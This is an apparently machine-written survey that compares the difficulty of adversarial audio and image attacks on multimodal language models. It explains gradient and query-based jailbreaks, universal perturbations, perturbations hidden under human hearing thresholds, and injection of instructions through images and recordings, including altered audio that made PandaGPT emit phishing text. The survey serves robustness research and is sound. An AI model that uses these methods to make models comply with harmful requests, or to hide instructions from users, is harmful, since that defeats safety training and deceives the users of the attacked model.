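# Why adversarial audio attacks differ in difficulty from adversarial image attacks

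## How pictures and sounds enter a language model, and how they are attacked

Many language models now accept pictures and recordings as well as text. A vision-language model takes images, an audio-language model takes sound, and an omni-model takes both. An adversarial attack deliberately alters the input, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model answers wrongly or complies with a harmful request its developers trained it to refuse. An input that makes the model comply with such a request is called a jailbreak.

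Pictures and recordings consist of numbers that an attacker can change by tiny amounts, whereas text changes only by whole tokens, the words and word fragments in a model's fixed vocabulary. An attacker with access to the model's internals can compute the gradient, which shows the direction in which to change each number in the input to bring the wanted answer closer, and how strongly each change would affect the result. This alone would suggest that pictures and sound are about equally easy to attack, and that both are easier to attack than text.

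The published results do not follow that pattern. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) attributes the early failures of automatic attacks on text largely to the discreteness of tokens, and contrasts language models with image models in this respect. But when *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models* (Krishnan, Stańczak and Klakow, 2026) tested one gradient attack on sound and another on text against the same four audio-language models, the attack on sound was consistently weaker. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks that used no gradients, presenting harmful requests as pictures of text and as spoken recordings, up to 7,200 times each with random alterations. Sound succeeded on more requests than pictures did, with 71% against 56% on OpenAI's GPT-4o (in its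 Realtime voice version for sound) and 59% against 25% on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Those figures describe models from 2024, not current ones.

Most of the explanations on offer point to some step between the raw signal and the language model.

### From pixels to image tokens

LLaVA is an open vision-language model that Liu, Li and colleagues introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). A photograph sent to it starts as a grid of pixels, each with three colour values. In the version of LLaVA that *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) examines, software first crops the photograph to a square, resizes it and divides it into 576 patches, in 24 rows of 24. The patches go into an encoder, the network that turns an image or a recording into vectors. LLaVA's encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, a transformer that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their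 captions. The 14 in its name is the width of a patch in pixels.

CLIP's vectors do not yet have the right size for the language model. Liu and colleagues write the remaining step as

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v, \qquad Z_v = g(X_v)$$

where $X_v$ is the image, $g$ the encoder, $Z_v$ the encoder's vectors and $W$ a matrix that they trained for the purpose. The resulting vectors $H_v$ have as many entries as the vectors that stand for words inside the language model. These are the image tokens. The language model receives them in one sequence with the words of the user's question.

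Everything from the resized pixels to the answer is differentiable, so an attacker can trace how each pixel affects the answer. Liu and colleagues kept CLIP's weights frozen through both stages of training, so LLaVA inherits whatever weaknesses CLIP had as an image model. In their survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) regard such inherited weaknesses as the primary vulnerability of encoders, for sound as much as for images.

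Newer models keep this layout but change its dimensions. The omni-model in *OmniGround* (2026) reads video frames at their native resolution, again in patches of 14 by 14 pixels. It then merges each two-by-two block of patches into one image token, which covers 28 by 28 pixels.

### From a waveform to audio tokens

A spoken sentence starts as a waveform, a long series of air pressure measurements. The encoder that reads it is usually Whisper, a speech recogniser that Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). Some developers build their own, similar encoders. *Whisper-AuT* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Omni's developers trained one from scratch on 20 million hours of audio, with nine tenths of the mix devoted to speech recognition.

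Suppose the sentence lasts three seconds and goes to Qwen2-Audio, which Chu, Xu and colleagues describe in *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (2024). Software resamples it to 16,000 measurements a second, giving 48,000 samples, and then computes a log-mel spectrogram, a table of sound energy by time and pitch band on a logarithmic scale. A 25-millisecond window moves along the waveform in 10-millisecond steps, and at each step the software records the energy in 128 bands, which are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones. Three seconds yield about 300 columns of 128 numbers. The table holds only magnitudes, so it omits the phase of the sound waves (where each wave is in its cycle).

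Whisper's encoder begins with two small convolutions. The second moves two columns at a time, so the 300 columns shrink to 150 positions of 20 milliseconds each, which a stack of transformer layers processes. Qwen2-Audio then pools neighbouring positions in pairs, leaving about 75 vectors that each cover some 40 milliseconds of speech. An adapter, the counterpart of LLaVA's matrix $W$, converts these vectors into audio tokens, the form the language model takes as input. Whisper handles sound in 30-second pieces, and *Stride-k Subsampling* (2026) reports 1,500 encoder positions and 750 audio tokens for a full piece. Other models shorten the sequence further. *Voxtral* (2025) has an adapter that reduces it fourfold, and *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) reduces its continuous input to one vector per second.

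Image models have no counterpart to the spectrogram. An attacker on LLaVA directly changes the numbers that enter the encoder. An attacker on Qwen2-Audio who wants a playable recording changes audio samples instead. Each sample falls into two or three overlapping windows and can affect every pitch band in them, so the attacker cannot set the spectrogram's cells one by one. Calculating the spectrogram is differentiable in principle, but Krishnan and colleagues had to rewrite parts of some models' released code before gradients would pass through it. They also avoided models with gradient shattering, the loss of a usable gradient at a step that rounds or is otherwise not differentiable.

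*OmniSIFT* (2026) describes the usual omni-model design, in which pictures and sound each have their own encoder and projector, and all the resulting tokens go to a single language model. This makes omni-models convenient for comparing image and audio attacks. If one kind of attack succeeds more easily than the other on the same omni-model, the difference cannot come from two different language models, though it can still come from unequal amounts of safety training on pictured and spoken requests.

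### Discrete codes and cascades

Qwen2-Audio passes continuous vectors to its language model, while some other models first turn sound into discrete codes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches using the same speech encoders in *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features?* To make the discrete codes, they sorted the encoder's vectors into 2,000 clusters and replaced each vector with its cluster's number. They then merged identical neighbours and combined frequent sequences into single codes, which typically cuts the sequence to 30–60% of its original length. The language model treats these codes as extra words in its vocabulary. SpeechGPT and AudioPaLM use clusters of this sort, while GLM-4-Voice and the Mini-Omni models use learned quantisers.

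The information an audio token preserves depends on how the token is made. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes phonetic tokens, which follow the sounds of speech and drop much of the speaker's identity, from codec tokens, which come from audio compression and keep acoustic detail. *WavChat* (2024), an earlier survey, found no consensus on whether continuous or discrete input is better. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* feeds its language model both.

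When a model converts speech into discrete codes, a small change to the recording leaves a code unchanged until the encoder's vector crosses the border of its cluster, and then the code switches to a different one. In tests by Wang and colleagues with Llama 3.1 8B and one of their two speech encoders, codes led to more errors than continuous vectors, and the gap was larger on noisy recordings. The share of words recognised wrongly was 2.56% for codes and 1.76% for continuous vectors on clean read speech, and 10.56% and 5.72% on a set of noisy recordings. These results do not support the idea that codes absorb small disturbances, but they bear on attacks only indirectly, because background noise is not optimised by an attacker.

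A cascade goes further and reduces sound to text. A speech recogniser writes a transcript, and a separate text model reads only that transcript. Arora and colleagues call the cascade a strong baseline for many tasks but list three drawbacks: it loses tone of voice, emotion and the speaker's identity, the recogniser's errors pass on to the text model, and running several systems in series takes time. They give sarcasm as an example of meaning that a transcript can lose. An attack through sound on the text model of a cascade has to change the transcript. In an end-to-end model, the language model receives the audio tokens themselves, so the sound could in principle also act through features that no transcript would show.

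### Perturbations, budgets and access

The change that an attacker adds to an input is the perturbation, usually written $\delta$, so that the model receives $x + \delta$ in place of the original $x$. The budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change that the attacker allows to any single value:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Krishnan and colleagues set $\epsilon = 0.001$ for sound. On the usual scale, where samples run from −1 to 1, this limits the change in each sample to a thousandth of the maximum amplitude. Audio researchers often report a signal-to-noise ratio instead, which expresses in decibels how much stronger the original recording is than the perturbation. Jain and colleagues give each kind of input its own perturbation budget, $\epsilon_i$, and their definition doesn't specify how the budgets for pictures and recordings should relate.

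In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's answers and must either query it many times, as Hughes and colleagues did, or compute the perturbation on another model and hope it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. A universal perturbation is meant to work on many requests. Krishnan and colleagues optimised theirs on eight harmful requests and tested it on 480 others. The success rate is the share of attempted requests or inputs on which an attack works.

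Researchers have studied attacks that use images or video more than attacks that use audio. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 58 involve images or video and 9 involve audio. The survey excludes preprints that have not been peer reviewed, so it may undercount recent work on audio. Still, much of what is treated as general knowledge about attacks on multimodal models is about images.

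### Two gradient attacks

The standard gradient attack on continuous input is projected gradient descent (PGD). Krishnan and colleagues use it on sound in this form:

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\!\left(\delta^{(t)} - \eta\,\frac{g^{(t)}}{\|g^{(t)}\|_2}\right), \qquad g^{(t)} = \nabla_\delta\, \mathcal{L}\big(y \mid q,\, x + \delta^{(t)}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original recording, $\delta^{(t)}$ the perturbation after $t$ steps, $q$ the harmful request and $y$ the answer the attacker wants. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as the model assigns $y$ a higher probability, and $g^{(t)}$ is its gradient with respect to the perturbation. Dividing $g^{(t)}$ by its length $\|g^{(t)}\|_2$ leaves only its direction, and $\eta$ sets how far each step moves. $\Pi_\epsilon$ then clips every value of the result to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.

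In the usual step on images, as *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it, the attacker keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount before clipping. In the version for sound, samples with larger gradients move further. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) argued that PGD is the strongest attack that uses only local gradient information. Its evidence came from networks that classify small images, and the claim may not hold when the attacker changes a waveform that is then converted to a spectrogram.

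For text, Zou and colleagues devised greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which appends a suffix of tokens to a request and improves the suffix step by step. At each step, it uses the gradient to shortlist promising replacements for every token in the suffix. It then runs the model on a random sample of suffixes, each with one of these replacements, and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

### What the attacker wants

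An attacker can use the same method for different goals. The easiest is to cause any error. For this, the attacker looks for a $\delta$ within the budget that makes the model's output, $F(x+\delta)$, differ as much as possible from the correct answer. A harder goal is to produce a chosen output, such as a particular false caption or transcript, so the attacker minimises the distance between $F(x+\delta)$ and that string. In a jailbreak, the attacker wants the model to comply with a harmful request, and the exact words do not matter.

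Whether a model complies is not a differentiable quantity, so attackers optimise for a substitute. Zou and colleagues optimised for an answer that opens by agreeing and restating the request, expecting the model to continue from there. They also note that specifying only the first token of the answer was often enough in earlier work on multimodal models. An attack can achieve the substitute without the goal, or the goal without the substitute. On the open model Vicuna, GCG obtained harmful behaviour for 99 of 100 requests but reproduced a prescribed string exactly in only 88 of 100 attempts. Krishnan and colleagues also optimise for an agreeing opening, but they count successes using a separate model that judges whether the answer is harmful.

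Studies also use the picture or recording for different purposes. Hughes and colleagues put the harmful request in it as written or spoken words, which the model must recognize correctly for the attack to work. Krishnan and colleagues give the request as text and use the sound, such as music or someone reading an audiobook, only to hold the perturbation. Accurate speech recognition therefore helps the attacker in spoken versions of the first kind of attack but isn't needed for the second. Music was the best carrier Krishnan and colleagues tested, and they suspect that intelligible speech interferes with the attack.

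## What it means for one attack to be harder than another

The claim that sound is harder to attack than pictures can rest on several measurements. Hughes and colleagues counted how many requests succeeded within 7,200 queries. Krishnan and colleagues, who compared sound with text, counted successes at one fixed budget. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, an earlier attack on a speech recogniser, Carlini and Wagner (2018) succeeded every time and reported how small they could make the perturbation. Difficulty also depends on how many requests a single attack must work on, because it may work on the requests used to compute it and fail on others.

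### Success, budget, effort and breadth

Let $\epsilon_i^*$ be the smallest budget at which an attack succeeds on request $i$. If the attack also succeeds at every larger budget, its success rate over $n$ requests at budget $\epsilon$ is

$$s(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\, i : \epsilon_i^* \le \epsilon \,\}$$

A success rate at a fixed budget is one point on a curve, and the smallest budget needed for each request determines the whole curve. If attack A succeeds on six of ten requests with a budget of 1 and needs 20 for the other four, while attack B needs 4 for every request, then A has the higher success rate at a budget of 1 but B has the higher rate at a budget of 4.

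| Measure | Attack A | Attack B | Easier attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate at a budget of 2 | 60% | 0% | A |
| Success rate at a budget of 5 | 60% | 100% | B |
| Median smallest budget | 1 | 4 | A |
| Mean smallest budget | 8.6 | 4 | B |

Attack A ranks as harder when a study tests only at a budget of 5, but attack B ranks as harder when the study reports the median smallest budget. Both rankings are valid, so *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a study of image classifiers, plots success against the whole range of budgets. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) also argues for reporting the whole curve, and computes it with attacks that search directly for the smallest successful perturbation.

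A fixed budget is least informative when it is so large that nearly every attack succeeds. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports white-box attacks on medical image classifiers with budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. The success rate against one family of models stayed between 99.5% and 100% across that range, so a test at any of those budgets could hardly have distinguished a weak model in that family from a slightly stronger one. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) avoids this problem by choosing each model's budget so that the best attack reduces the model's accuracy to about 50%.

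The smallest budget also has a weakness as a measure of difficulty, because researchers know only the smallest one they have found. Carlini and Wagner made the speech recogniser DeepSpeech transcribe phrases of their choice with a mean distortion of −31 dB relative to the original recording. With a better loss function, they reached −38 dB against the same network, though only when a simpler method was used to turn its output into text. Some of the difficulty they first measured therefore came from their attack.

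Success rates can also show that an attack is weak. Any perturbation that fits a budget of 0.0001 also fits a budget of 0.1, so the best attainable success rate cannot fall as the budget grows. If the measured rate falls, the method has missed perturbations that exist. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), a one-step attack on an image classifier became less successful at large budgets, while iterative attacks on the same classifier soon reached 100%.

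Something similar may have happened with sound. In *I am bad*, Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) attacked the audio-language model SALMONN-7B with budgets from 0.0001 to 0.1 and got their strongest result with the smallest budget. They conclude that even a tight budget leaves enough room for the harmful signal. That seems right, but the result also suggests their method made poor use of the larger budgets.

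*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends checking an attack by removing the budget. An unbounded attack should eventually reach 100% success, if only by turning the input into a real example of the other class, so an attack that falls short is being misapplied. This argument only partly applies to jailbreaks. An attacker can always replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, but there may be no recording that makes a model comply with a given request.

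Effort is difficult to compare because the units differ. Krishnan and colleagues gave their text attack and their sound attack 1,000 steps each, and the text attack converged within a few hundred while the sound attack improved more slowly. But each text step tries 32 candidate suffixes, so equal numbers of steps did not mean equal computation. Running time also depends on the implementation. Carlini and Wagner needed about an hour on a graphics processor to alter one recording, but a few minutes per recording when they computed ten at once.

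Breadth varies just as much between studies. Kim, Dingeto and colleagues (2025), in *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial*, computed perturbations for particular answers to 23 harmful requests. The universal perturbation of Krishnan and colleagues had to work on new requests, which is much harder. Gupta and colleagues also tested breadth over recordings by optimising a one-second snippet on four recordings and placing it in front of a fifth, where it succeeded on 28.3% of requests on average. Success rates from the first study therefore measure a different kind of ease from those in the other two.

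### The same budget on a picture and on a recording

Audio researchers adopted the budget $\epsilon$ from work on images. Carlini and Wagner say they followed the convention of most image researchers, who had settled on limiting the largest change to any pixel. Sharing this convention does not make values of $\epsilon$ comparable, because the same change can be large relative to one signal and tiny relative to another.

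A signal-to-noise ratio puts the two on a common footing. Let $P_x$ be the average power of the original signal, $P_\delta$ that of the perturbation, and $\sigma = \sqrt{P_x}$ the typical size of the signal's values. No value of the perturbation exceeds $\epsilon$, so $P_\delta$ is at most $\epsilon^2$, and

$$\text{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{P_x}{P_\delta} \;\ge\; 20\log_{10}\frac{\sigma}{\epsilon}$$

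Take a photograph with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a budget of 8/255, a common choice for images. Let the signal be the variation around the photograph's average brightness, and assume a contrast (the standard deviation of the pixel values) of 0.25. For the recording, take the budget of 0.001 that Krishnan and colleagues used and assume a speech level of 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1:

$$20\log_{10}\frac{0.25}{8/255} \approx 18\ \text{dB}, \qquad 20\log_{10}\frac{0.05}{0.001} \approx 34\ \text{dB}$$

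The 16 dB gap means the limit on the recording is about six times stricter relative to the signal. Both figures are minimums, because a perturbation does not have to use its full budget at every value.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Quiet speech at a level of 0.01 would lower the recording's minimum to 20 dB, and a hazy photograph with a contrast of 0.1 would lower the picture's minimum to 10 dB. The result also depends on whether a picture's average brightness counts as signal. If it does, and it is 0.5, the photograph's minimum rises to 25 dB and the recording's limit is less than three times stricter. This choice doesn't affect recordings, because sound pressure swings around zero and so averages about zero.

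Decibel figures from different papers need the same care. Carlini and Wagner's −31 dB is the ratio of the perturbation's largest sample to the recording's largest sample, about 1 to 35. It doesn't measure average power, and one loud click in the recording would improve the figure without making the perturbation any quieter.

### What listeners notice

Even an equal signal-to-noise ratio would not make two perturbations equally noticeable. A loud sound makes the ear less sensitive to quieter sounds close to it in pitch and time, an effect called psychoacoustic masking. A faint hiss can be inaudible during a vowel and audible in the pause after it, even though its amplitude hasn't changed. The ear's sensitivity also varies with pitch when no other sound is present, so a hum and a whistle of equal amplitude can differ greatly in loudness. Masking occurs in vision too, and foliage can hide speckles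 that would be visible against a clear sky. But the rules for one sense can't be used to work out how much image noise is as noticeable as a given amount of audio noise.

MP3 compression relies on masking to discard sounds that people would not hear. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used the same model of hearing to decide where to put a perturbation. For each moment $t$ and frequency band $k$ of a recording, they calculated a hearing threshold $H(t,k)$ and tried to keep the change to the spectrum, $D(t,k)$, below it:

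$$D(t,k) \le H(t,k)$$

The researchers attacked Kaldi, a speech recogniser of that period, and tried to make it output a sentence of their choice. A parameter $\lambda$ set how many decibels the attack could exceed the threshold by. They scored audibility by how many decibels the change rose above the threshold, averaged over the recording.

Respecting the thresholds made the attack much harder. Without thresholds, the recogniser got 2% of the words in the attacker's sentence wrong after 500 steps on speech recordings. The error rate was 36% with $\lambda$ at 20 dB and 138% with $\lambda$ at 0 (inserted words can push the rate above 100%). An attack can therefore be easy under a plain limit on the size of changes to the audio samples but difficult under a limit on what people hear.

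Their results also show that a perturbation can have a better signal-to-noise ratio and still be more audible. The ratio was higher at $\lambda = 20$ than at $\lambda = 0$ (21.8 vs. 19.4 dB), but the average excess over the hearing threshold was also higher (5.5 vs. 3.1 dB). The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the ratios cover only successful attacks, while the audibility scores cover all attacks. In a listening test, people rated $\lambda = 0$ slightly higher than $\lambda = 20$, but the difference was not statistically significant. They clearly preferred both to perturbations made without hearing thresholds.

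Gupta and colleagues describe a later attack by Qin and colleagues (2019) as an extension of Carlini and Wagner's method, designed to make the perturbation imperceptible and keep it effective when the sound is degraded. Both attacks date from a time when attacks targeted a speech recogniser's transcript.

A perturbation can be audible without making the speech harder to understand. Schönherr and colleagues asked 22 listeners to write down what they heard, and the listeners got 12.6% of the words wrong for both the original and the altered recordings. None of them made out the hidden sentence. But in the quality test, where listeners could compare the versions directly, they usually rated the original higher, so the perturbation was still audible.

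Researchers often estimate intelligibility automatically with short-time objective intelligibility (STOI), which compares short segments of the altered speech with the clean original. A score near 1 predicts that people will understand nearly every word. Clear speech can score well even with a steady hiss behind it that anyone would notice. The score also has little meaning when the carrier is music.

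Masking thresholds better indicate whether anyone would notice an attack, but they are based on a model of typical hearing, and only a listening test can check them directly. The test's result depends on whether listeners can compare the audio with the original, which a victim normally could not do.

### From 0.001 to 0.5

Papers on audio jailbreaks use very different budgets. Krishnan and colleagues took their budget of 0.001 from Gupta and colleagues, who work with samples between −1 and 1 and report that the added noise is inaudible at 0.001 or less. Kim and colleagues also scale their recordings from −1 to 1, but they tested budgets of 0.01, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50. If Krishnan and colleagues used the same scale, the two largest of these budgets are 48 and 54 dB above 0.001. At 0.50, the attacker may change each sample by up to half of full amplitude.

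Kim and colleagues also measured the altered recordings:

| Budget | Largest measured change | Signal-to-noise ratio | STOI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.42 | 7.1 dB | 0.94 |
| 0.10 | 0.58 | 3.7 dB | 0.73 |
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 2.0 dB | 0.66 |
| 0.50 | 0.81 | 1.8 dB | 0.67 |

The first two columns cannot both describe the same perturbation on the same scale, because the largest change exceeds the budget in every row. If the measured changes are correct, even the smallest setting exceeds a limit of 0.001 by about 52 dB. The signal-to-noise ratios, which don't depend on the scale, also indicate large perturbations. At 7.1 dB the noise has about a fifth of the power of the speech, and at 1.8 dB it has about two thirds. In the worked example, a budget of 0.001 kept the noise below a 2,500th of the power of the speech.

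Kim and colleagues nevertheless describe the perturbations as imperceptible. In their listening test, people judged whether a recording sounded like the sentence it was based on, and a listener can say yes despite hearing a good deal of noise. The test therefore measures recognition of the sentence, which is closer to what STOI measures than to audibility. Success stayed between 85.5% and 88.4% at all four budgets, so the study doesn't show how small a perturbation would have been enough.

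Krishnan and colleagues' comparison of sound and text attacks has the opposite problem. Their sound attack had to keep its changes within 0.001, while their text attack could add a string of visible gibberish limited only by its length. The sound attack was weaker, but that result applies to nearly inaudible sound, and a looser limit might have changed it.

### What a fair comparison requires

A fair comparison of images and audio would use the same omni-model, requests, desired answer and judge for both. The picture and the recording should either both present the request or both merely hold a perturbation. When Kim and colleagues had two automatic judges score the same answers from Phi-4-Multimodal, one gave a success rate of 85.5% and the other 73.9%. Each kind of input also needs a baseline without optimisation, since Gupta and colleagues found that random noise alone jailbroke their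 model on 8% of requests.

Researchers could match the budgets by how noticeable the perturbations are, since neither an equal $\epsilon$ nor an equal signal-to-noise ratio makes the comparison fair. They could ask volunteers to compare altered pictures and recordings with the originals, find the size of perturbation that half of them notice, and express every budget as a multiple of that size. They could then plot attack success over a wide range of multiples, including some large enough to show whether each attack keeps improving as its budget grows.

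Both attacks should get the same amount of computation, and each should be tuned for its own kind of input, because a method borrowed from images may handle waveforms badly. Both should also use the same type of perturbation, either a new one for each input or a universal one. If the two curves still cross, neither kind of input is easier to attack overall, and which one is easier depends on how noticeable a change the attacker can accept.

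## What comparisons of audio and image attacks have found

Researchers have compared image and audio attacks in two main ways. Some had the model's weights and used gradients to alter both kinds of input to the same encoders or chatbot. Which kind was easier to attack varied with the encoder, the budget and the attack. Others, without using gradients, sent altered images and recordings to commercial models and counted the harmful answers. Audio was usually easier to attack in these studies when researchers tried both on the same family of models.

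### Gradient attacks on shared encoders

ImageBind and AudioCLIP are open sets of encoders that turn pictures, sounds and text into vectors in one shared space. Their training places matching items close together, so a photograph of a dog, a recording of barking and the word "dog" have similar vectors. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, altered pictures and recordings so that their vectors would match the vector of an unrelated text. They minimised

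$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \cos\big(\theta(x+\delta),\ \theta'(y)\big)$$

where $x$ is the picture or recording, $y$ the text the attacker has chosen, $\theta$ the encoder for pictures or sound and $\theta'$ the encoder for text. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Zhang and colleagues ran PGD with 7,500 steps on 100 images from ImageNet and 100 recordings from AudioSet, giving each a random target label. An attack succeeded if the altered input's vector was closer to the target label's vector than to any other label's.

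| Input | Budget | Success on ImageBind | Success on AudioCLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picture | 1/255 (0.004) | 93% | 90% |
| Picture | 4/255 (0.016) | 100% | 100% |
| Picture | 16/255 (0.063) | 100% | 100% |
| Sound | 0.005 | 13% | 93% |
| Sound | 0.01 | 67% | 98% |
| Sound | 0.05 | 100% | 99% |
| Sound | 0.5 | 100% | 99% |

Image attacks with a budget of 16/255 and audio attacks with a budget of 0.05 succeed almost equally often on both sets of encoders. Audio attacks succeed less often only on ImageBind at small budgets. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they matched recordings to captions instead of labels. On ImageBind, the success rate was 1% at a budget of 0.005, 48% at 0.01 and 99% at 0.05, while on AudioCLIP it was already 90% at 0.005.

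These results don't show that ImageBind resists audio attacks better than AudioCLIP does. ImageBind takes in a mel spectrogram, so the budget limits the change to each cell, while AudioCLIP takes in a waveform, so the budget limits the change to each sample. A budget of 0.005 is therefore not equivalent for the two models, and audio attacks may have done poorly on ImageBind simply because the limit was strict. However, an attacker who needs a playable file can't set the spectrogram's cells one by one, so the 100% result at 0.05 may overstate what that attacker could do.

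The two sets of encoders also differ in training. AudioCLIP's developers trained it on pairs of sounds and texts. ImageBind was trained without such pairs, and its sounds and texts ended up close together only because both had been matched with pictures. Zhang and colleagues varied the type of training and the form of the input together, so their results can't separate the effects of one from the other.

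Image and audio attacks on AudioCLIP also differed in a way that success rates don't show. The average cosine similarity between altered images and their target texts rose from 0.36 at the smallest budget to 0.81 at 32/255. For audio it rose only from 0.34 to 0.41, although the budget grew a hundredfold. Either no recording gets much closer to a text in AudioCLIP's embedding space, or PGD failed to find the recordings that do. The audio attack still succeeded 99% of the time, because the recording only had to be closer to the target label than to the other labels.

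A weak match may be enough to change a label but not for other uses. In a test without gradients, Zhang and colleagues altered pictures until their average cosine similarity with the target was 0.26. This changed the label in 98% of cases but almost never changed what an image generator produced from the vector. After more queries the similarity reached 0.37, and the generator's output matched the attacker's target 38% of the time. So attacking AudioCLIP through sound could be as easy as attacking it through pictures when the attacker wants a wrong label, but harder when the attacker needs a close match.

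Some kinds of images are harder to attack than others. Zhang and colleagues also attacked thermal images on ImageBind, switching their labels between "person" and "street". They needed a perturbation budget of 8/255 for complete success, compared with 4/255 or less for ordinary photographs. They suspect this is partly because a thermal image has one channel instead of three, which leaves fewer values to change.

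### A different target changes the order

Dou, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models*, reran this attack on ImageBind alongside their own, CrossFire. They noticed that a picture's vector is usually closer to that of a similar picture than to that of a matching text. A photograph of a tiger had a cosine similarity of 0.67 with a computer-generated tiger but only 0.29 with the words "A huge tiger". CrossFire therefore uses a generative model to turn the attacker's text into a picture or sound, then alters the input to bring its vector closer to that of the result.

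The loss is otherwise almost the same. CrossFire minimises the squared distance between two normalised vectors, and for vectors $a$ and $b$ of length 1,

$$\|a-b\|_2^2 = 2 - 2\cos(a,b)$$

so both attacks reduce the angle between the input and a target. What differs is mainly the target.

Dou and colleagues used "A huge tiger" as the target for pictures and "A tiger is barking" for sounds. They passed the altered input's vector to an image generator and counted the attack as a success if a classifier, given a list of ten animals, labeled the generated picture "a tiger". The table gives results for ImageNet pictures and AudioCaps recordings. The paired budgets are numerically close but not equally strict.

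| Budget (picture / sound) | Text target: picture | Text target: sound | CrossFire: picture | CrossFire: sound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/255 / 0.005 | 19% | 12% | 23% | 27% |
| 4/255 / 0.01 | 48% | 19% | 76% | 87% |
| 16/255 / 0.05 | 51% | 76% | 98% | 94% |
| 32/255 / 0.1 | 57% | 82% | 99% | 96% |

When the target is text, attacks succeed more often on images at small budgets and on audio at large ones. CrossFire reverses this order, with smaller gaps. The other datasets that Dou and colleagues tested follow the same pattern. At a budget of 4/255, CrossFire succeeded on 74% to 81% of images across four datasets, compared with 84% and 87% of recordings from two datasets at a budget of 0.01. At the next pair of budgets in the table, it succeeded on 96% to 98% of images and on 90% and 94% of recordings.

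The choice of target affected success more than whether the input was an image or audio. Switching from the older attack to CrossFire raised success by 47 percentage points for images at 16/255 and by 68 points for audio at 0.01. The largest gap between images and audio in any row of the table is 29 points. Results from the older attack alone could have led a researcher to conclude that images are much harder to attack than audio at large budgets, but much of that difficulty came from using text as the target.

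The comparison still has weaknesses. Dou and colleagues used a single target for each kind of input, and a barking tiger is an unusual target. The sound attack also started further from its target. Before any change, the average cosine similarity with the converted target was 0.19 for AudioCaps recordings and 0.42 for ImageNet pictures.

Dou and colleagues also report AudioCaps results with AudioCLIP in place of ImageBind, but these are hard to treat as independent evidence. CrossFire's cosines and its success rates on generated pictures match the ImageBind figures to two decimal places at every budget, which is unlikely for two separately trained encoders. For the older attack at a budget of 0.05, Dou and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.76, whereas Zhang and colleagues found 0.40 on AudioCLIP with AudioSet recordings and 0.47 with AudioCaps recordings.

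### Pictures and sound against one chatbot

An encoder has no safety training and doesn't write answers, so a successful attack on ImageBind doesn't show that a chatbot built on it would obey the attacker. *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) tested this on PandaGPT, which connects ImageBind's encoders to the language model Vicuna. The paper also tested attacks on LLaVA, but only through images.

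In the attack that Bagdasaryan and colleagues studied, the victim is the chatbot's user. The attacker sends the user a picture or an audio clip, the user asks the chatbot to describe it, and the chatbot answers with text that the attacker chose. To find the perturbation to the picture or clip, the researchers used the sign of the gradient, as is usual for images, to make each token of the chosen text more likely given the tokens before it.

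An altered picture and an altered recording each made PandaGPT output a phishing message. Another altered recording made the chatbot state an instruction to mention Italy and then follow it in later answers. This second type of attack relies on the conversation history, because the model rereads the instruction in the chatbot's first answer with every new question. The chatbot could still discuss what the original recording contained.

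PandaGPT is useful for a comparison because pictures and sounds reach its language model in the same form. ImageBind compresses a whole picture or recording into a single vector, the size of one token in the language model. Zhang and colleagues add that PandaGPT's developers fine-tuned it only on pictures paired with text, so it sometimes describes a sound as though it were a picture. The language model evidently didn't need training on sound for an attack through sound to work.

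Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked PandaGPT through images and through audio, using the same optimiser, the same initial learning rate and 500 passes for both. They present a handful of examples as proofs of concept, report no success rates and set no limit on the size of the perturbation. Their study therefore shows that both kinds of attack can work with similar effort, but not which kind fails more often or needs the larger perturbation. They also tried adding the instruction to the input as visible text or audible speech, and neither worked on the models they tested.

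### Rankings that go through text

Krishnan and colleagues compared sound with text but did not test attacks on images. They tested four models, Audio Flamingo 3, Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemma 3N, using harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection. They added the perturbation to music, an audiobook reading and two telephone conversations, and repeated their experiments with five random seeds. They used Llama Guard 3, a safety model, to judge the answers.

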